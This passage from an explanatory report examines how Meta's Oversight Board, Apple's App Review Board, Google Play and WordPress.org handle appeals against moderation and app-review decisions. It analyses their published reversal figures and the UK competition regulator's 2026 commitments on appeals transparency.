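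A single fault can also produce errors faster than people can appeal them. Meta reported that a bug briefly more than doubled wrongful removals in late 2025. In October 2026 the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) complained of "recurring enforcement failures" around elections, after Meta removed accounts of the US protest movement No Kings and restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. According to Combs (2026), in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, Meta blamed technical glitches. If so, a better reading of the rules would not have prevented these failures. The co-chairs added that Meta still had no public metrics that properly evaluate its enforcement during elections, although the Board had called for them after Brazil's 2022 vote.

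The Oversight Board has had more effect on Meta's systems when it examined them directly. Its review of cross-check, a program that gives prominent users' posts extra review before removal, led to 32 recommendations. One was to clear the backlogs that let violating posts stay up for weeks or months, which a ruling on a single post could not have done. Meta later told the Board that, by its own figures, the time to resolve 90% of the program's review tasks fell by 96% between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023.

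Individual cases can still point to wider problems, as the Colombian cartoon did. They are most useful when the body that hears them can demand data about similar decisions and publish what it finds. Meta answered all the Board's questions in the account-ban case, but the Board says it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like", and Appeals Centre Europe often can't obtain the disputed post.

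## How software stores handle appeals

Meta mostly judges posts that are already online, whereas Apple and Google check an app before anyone can download it. A developer can therefore often get past a rejection by changing the app and resubmitting it, so appeals are a small part of what happens to rejected apps. Apple's public figures leave out the most common kind of decision.

### From rejection to Apple's App Review Board

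Apple's *App Store* (2025), a risk assessment that EU law requires, explains that every app and update gets both an automated and a human review. In principle, then, a person has reviewed a submission before Apple rejects it, and an appeal gives it a second human review.

If Apple's reviewer can't sign in to the budgeting app from the opening section, Apple rejects the app and cites a guideline. The developer then replies with a test account and resubmits. *App Review*, Apple's guide for developers, describes this route. More than 40% of unresolved issues fall under the completeness guideline, which covers crashes, placeholder text and missing information. In most of those cases, an appeal would waste time.

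An appeal makes more sense if the developer thinks Apple misunderstood the app or treated them unfairly. The developer writes to the App Review Board with specific reasons why the app complies. Apple allows one appeal per rejected submission and asks developers to answer any outstanding questions first.

Apple says it reviews 90% of submissions in less than 24 hours. At last year's volume, the other 10% would be about 910,000 submissions, so Apple's figure is consistent with the long waits that game studios described to Mobilegamer.biz. The guide gives no such figure for appeals. In *Questions about App Review Board*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one developer was still waiting about two weeks after appealing. Apple's support staff suggested talking to the reviewer who kept rejecting the app. This is only one side of one case, but it is a bad sign if an appeal sends the developer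 back to the reviewer who made the disputed decision.

The Board's independence is also unclear. According to Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025), staff who monitor published apps can refer difficult issues to it. If the Board advised on a removal and then heard the appeal, it would be reviewing its own advice. Apple's guide doesn't explain who sits on the Board or how it avoids this.

### What Apple's tools learn from people

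Apple discloses very little about how human decisions affect its automated tools. It says it continually trains the tools that monitor published apps, partly to "factor in learning from human-based decision-making". These tools look for malware and bait-and-switch apps, which change what they do after approval. They also scan customer reviews for signs of trouble. A person decides what to do about any app the tools flag.

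That statement doesn't mention appeals, and it covers monitoring after publication, not the review that leads to a rejection. So it isn't evidence that a successful appeal changes how Apple screens later apps. WordPress.org does tell plugin authors that their reports of false positives improve its checks.

Apple also declines to publish accuracy figures for its automated tools. According to Rijo, Apple argues that error rates don't apply because people make the decisions. But people tend to accept what a machine flags, as the experiments on automation bias found, and a violation that the tools miss may never reach a person. The argument also fits Apple's own figures poorly. For the first half of 2025, Apple counted 7.1 million measures based solely on automated detection, which, according to a footnote, include customer ratings and reviews that software removed by itself.

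### Challenging the guideline itself

In 2020 Apple promised to stop holding up bug fixes over guideline violations, except for legal issues, and to let developers challenge a guideline as well as a decision. Based on other developers' complaints, Friedman thinks Apple hasn't kept the first promise. Apple's guide still includes that promise, with an added exception for safety issues.

Developers can now challenge a guideline in an appeal to Apple's App Review Board or suggest a change on a public form. *Commitments Concerning App Certainty and Developer Requests for Interoperability* (2026), Apple's promises to the UK's competition regulator, includes both routes. An operator should have a separate channel like this for objections to its rules, but this one is weak because Apple promises only to consider suggestions. Meta, by contrast, has to respond publicly to each of the Oversight Board's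 recommendations, even those it declines.

Apple's annual figures don't include the number of challenges to its guidelines or their results, so outsiders can't tell whether any challenge has changed a guideline. The UK commitments won't fix this, because they don't require a separate count of challenges to guidelines.

Apple may give quite different reasons for a change. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, quotes Apple's statement on a recent update, which refers to "new risks and novel user experiences". Tsai pairs the statement with a WIRED investigation of more than 400 connected apps and domains. Many of the apps posed as everyday services, such as language lessons. Once a user downloaded one, a server controlled whether it showed the harmless version or a tool for making sexual images from people's photos.

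Apple acknowledged that its guidelines already banned such apps. Tsai objects that stronger wording doesn't help when review can't detect an app that hides its purpose. Appeals wouldn't have exposed the problem either, since the developers had no reason to appeal once their apps had been approved.

### What Apple's figures count

According to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, the company reviewed 9,100,620 submissions worldwide in 2025 and rejected 2,093,244 of them, or 23%. The report lists 387,087 submissions as approved after rejection. Apple also removed 166,899 apps from the store. Developers filed 26,305 appeals against removals, and Apple restored 423 apps.

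The report doesn't include the number of appeals against rejected submissions, even though rejections outnumbered removals by more than twelve to one. The number of apps approved after rejection can't be used instead, because it could include apps that developers fixed and apps that a reviewer accepted after an explanation, as well as apps that won on appeal, and Apple doesn't separate them. About 65% of rejections cited the performance section of the guidelines, which includes the completeness rule, so many of the later approvals were probably for apps that developers had fixed.

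Apple's other reports cover different decisions:

| Period and area | What people challenged | Challenges | Reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, worldwide | Removals of apps | 26,305 | 423 | 1.6% |
| 2025, worldwide | Terminations of developer accounts | 10,127 | 499 | 4.9% |
| First half of 2025, EU | All kinds of complaint, decided cases only | 1,003 | 179 | 18% |
| First half of 2026, EU | Removals and limits on visibility | 828 | 268, including 32 in part | 32% |
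| First half of 2026, EU | Suspensions and terminations of accounts | 370 | 8 | 2.2% |

In the first half of 2025, Apple received 1,337 complaints in the EU. It upheld 824 decisions and reversed 179, and 334 complaints were still pending. The median time to a decision was 15 days.

The 1.6% covers only app removals, while the 18% combines five complaint systems, which deal with reports of illegal content, removed customer reviews, App Review Board cases, business complaints and restrictions on ads. The 18% counts a restored customer review the same as a restored app, so the two figures don't show that Apple is eleven times as likely to change its mind in Europe.

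The mix of complaints can greatly affect the combined reversal rate. In the 2026 figures, the rate for removals and account decisions together was 23% (276 of 1,198). If twice as many people had complained about account decisions, with the same success rate, the combined rate would have fallen to 18% without any change in how Apple decided cases. The 32% rate for removals may also combine different kinds of cases, since the EU figures count deleted customer reviews as removals along with apps.

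Apple says its worldwide rate is low because most of the removals that developers appeal involve illegality or fraud, so most of those appeals fail. This is plausible, because scammers have a lot to gain from appealing, but it is also partly circular, since an appeal is supposed to test whether the finding of fraud was right. The 423 restorations are 0.25% of the year's removals. That figure is a minimum for wrongful removals, and the real error rate could be almost anything above it.

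The 8 reversals among 370 account complaints are just as ambiguous. Apple may be right about nearly every account it closes, most of the people who complain may be fraudsters, or its reviewers may rarely change their minds. Only an audit could show how many terminations are wrong. Rijo calculates that there was about one complaint for every 9,800 terminations, but those terminations include customer and advertiser accounts. Developers are far more likely to object, and filed about one appeal for every 19 developer accounts terminated worldwide in 2025.

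Rejections are missing from the European figures on moderation for a different reason. Apple treats its review before publication as coming before any "content moderation decisions", so it reports removals but not rejections. The EU's procedural rights may not cover submissions that a store never published. Apple includes App Review Board cases in its count of complaints, but it doesn't specify whether those cases include appeals against rejections. Developers can't work out their chance of winning such an appeal from any of these figures.

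### Reports from outsiders

Anyone in the EU can report an app to Apple as illegal. Apple received 2,120 such notices in the first half of 2025 and acted on 496, with a median time of four days. About 70% of the notices concerned intellectual property disputes, which Apple says the parties generally settle themselves. This route therefore mostly serves people protecting a brand or copyright, and does less for people an app has deceived.

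Appeals by rejected developers can't catch harmful apps that a store has approved, and many people may download such an app before the store removes it. Rijo reports that apps Apple removed in the first half of 2026 had 260 million downloads. That figure gives only a rough idea of the exposure, because Apple also removes apps that are merely outdated.

People can also misuse reports to get an app removed. In August 2026 Apple briefly removed the messaging app Telegram after someone planted illegal content there and reported it anonymously. A store can usually keep an app available while it hears the developer's side, but waiting is much harder to justify when the report appears to show serious illegal content. In those cases, a quick appeal is the developer's main protection.

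### Google Play and an open registry

Google relies more on software than Apple does. *Play’s existing practices and policies relating to app review* (2026) describes how Google's automated systems screen every app and update, and how an expert reviews a submission if the screening finds a possible violation that needs human review. An app that passes the screening can reach the store without anyone looking at it. Google doesn't say there whether software can also reject an app without a person. If it can, the appeal may be the first time anyone at Google looks at the case.

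Google (2026) describes its appeal process in its commitments to the UK regulator. The developer follows a link in the rejection notice and receives a case number and an expected response time. A reviewer with relevant expertise, who took no part in the original decision, then considers whether there was a violation. Google reverses the decision if the reviewer finds none. Otherwise, the reviewer also considers whether the penalty was appropriate, given its severity and the developer's history.

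It makes sense to record whether an app broke the rules separately from whether the penalty was appropriate. Suppose Google suspends an app over a misleading screenshot. The reviewer may agree that the screenshot broke the rules but find suspension too harsh. The record should then show that the classifier was right about the violation and that Google chose the wrong penalty. An overturn rate that combined the two would overstate how often the classifier was wrong.

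A UK developer who loses an appeal can apply for mediation through the Centre for Effective Dispute Resolution, an outside body. Google can then reverse its decision, agree to mediate, or refuse because the dispute is out of scope or Google's evidence clearly shows a violation. Letting Google refuse whenever it considers a violation clear is a serious limit, because a developer whom Google has confidently misjudged most needs an outsider's view. A completed mediation binds neither side.

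The open plugin directory at WordPress.org gives the appeal even more work to do, since its release checks can block a new version without any human review:

| | Apple | Google Play | WordPress.org release checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review before a rejection | Always, according to Apple | When screening finds that a case needs it | None |
| What the notice contains | The guidelines at issue and an explanation | An explanation and a link to the appeal form | A risk score, a summary, and the file and line |
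| Who decides the appeal | The App Review Board | A reviewer who did not make the first decision | A member of the Plugins Team |

WordPress.org's notice is the easiest of the three to answer because it points to a particular line of code. It can do this partly because its checks look for security flaws, which can usually be found at a specific place in the code. Apple's guidelines also cover matters of judgment, such as whether an app has enough lasting value, which can't be settled by pointing to a line of code.

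### The UK commitments

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) accepted commitments from Apple and Google that took effect on April 1, 2026. Apple promises to explain how a rejected submission breaks the guidelines and to give developers the right to appeal to the App Review Board. It also promises to judge each app by the guidelines in force when the developer submitted it, even if they change while the app is in the queue. Google promises the appeal process described above. Unlike Google, Apple does not promise that the appeal will go to someone who took no part in the original decision.

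Most of the 53 responses to the CMA's consultation opposed the voluntary commitments, and many called for binding requirements instead. Steptoe's *The United Kingdom Competition and Markets Authority Demurs from Imposing Conduct Requirements* reports doubts about independence and criticism that the commitments do little more than codify existing processes.

The CMA partly agrees with the first point. It says it aimed to codify some existing safeguards, go further in some areas, and make the processes more transparent. Google's *An update on the CMA’s assessment of our mobile ecosystem* (2026) describes the company's existing practices as fair. The CMA also admits that it can't directly enforce the commitments, though it can move to binding requirements if they fail. It chose commitments because they were faster and left staff free for other work.

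The critics are mostly right that the appeals themselves offer little new. Developers could already appeal to the App Review Board, and Apple had let them challenge guidelines since 2020. The reporting is new, and it could matter more than another promise of fairness.

During the consultation, the Coalition for App Fairness, a developers' group, asked for a timeline for appeals and a ban on using app review to retaliate. In response, Apple and Google added assurances against retaliation, but they did not accept a deadline for appeals. The CMA reasoned that appeals depend on their facts and need more input from developers. Apple will instead publish the share of appeals it completes within 60 days, and Google will publish the median time it takes to act on a complaint. Sixty days is a long time for Apple, which aims to decide 90% of submissions within one day. An appeal completed within 60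 days could still come too late for a seasonal app, such as one for a summer festival.

The first public figures on appeals are due by March 31, 2027. For UK developers, Apple must report rejections, appeals against them, and apps approved because an appeal succeeded. It must report appeals against removals separately. Outsiders will then be able to calculate the overturn rate and a minimum error rate for rejections, which they can't do now. For example, if Apple reported 40,000 rejections, 1,000 appeals and 250 successes, the overturn rate would be 25%. At least 0.6% of rejections would have been wrong, assuming each success corrected a real error in that year's rejections.

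Google's first report was due by September 30, 2026, but it only had to cover figures such as submission volumes and rejection rates. Its annual report will give the combined number of complaints and appeals and the share of decisions it reversed. These figures will be less useful than Apple's list unless Google chooses to separate rejected apps from removed ones.

Apple also had to give the CMA confidential figures for the second half of 2025 by the end of May 2026, so the regulator probably knows more about Apple's appeals than developers do. The CMA planned to publish a first update on both companies before the end of 2026, but its web page for the Apple case, *Apple's mobile platform*, listed none as of December 5.

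### Rulings that other developers can use

None of these reports contains rulings that another developer could rely on. The closest is Apple's *App Store annual report on P2B internal complaint-handling system*, which covers complaints from businesses under the EU's platform-to-business regulation. From July 2024 to July 2025, Apple received 48 complaints about restricted apps and terminated accounts, and took four days on average to handle them. It reversed five decisions and gave a short anonymous reason for each.

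Over the five years in the report, Apple reversed 22 of 211 decisions. Its explanations fall into four groups:

| Reason Apple gave | Reversals |
|---|---|
| The developer fixed the problem, or sent a plan or information to address it | 14 |
| An investigation found evidence in favor of the account | 5 |
| The developer clarified an issue or sent supporting information | 2 |
| The developer settled a dispute with another developer | 1 |

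Apple granted most of these reversals because developers had put something right, so they don't suggest that the original decision was wrong. This is a good use of a complaint system but a poor source of precedent. Even the five investigations are of little use to other developers, because Apple doesn't name the guideline, the evidence or the feature that caused the trouble. Developers can learn that a good improvement plan sometimes works, but not what to put in one.

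Apple publishes its guidelines and promises to explain material changes to them. It also offers developers 30-minute video appointments to discuss how the guidelines apply. An appointment helps the developer who attends, but another developer with the same question has to book a separate one. Google answers some questions about particular apps in a public help forum, where others can read the answers. This is closer to shared guidance, although Google doesn't promise that its reviewers will follow a forum answer.

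Without published rulings, developers have to infer the rules from other apps in the store. The developer on Apple's forum removed a feature after Apple said it was no longer allowed, then saw a competitor offering it. The developer put it back, and Apple approved that version and several later updates before rejecting the same feature again. The competitor's app was weak evidence that the feature was allowed, since Apple could have admitted it by mistake, but even repeated approvals of the developer's own app turned out to be unreliable evidence.

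If Apple had published a short ruling on that feature, both developers would have known how the rule applied to them. Apple could leave out the apps' names and wait until after release to publish if a product was unannounced. In rulings on fraud or malware, it would also have to omit details that help attackers. Apple has already promised UK developers an explanation of every rejection, so it has to do much of the writing anyway.
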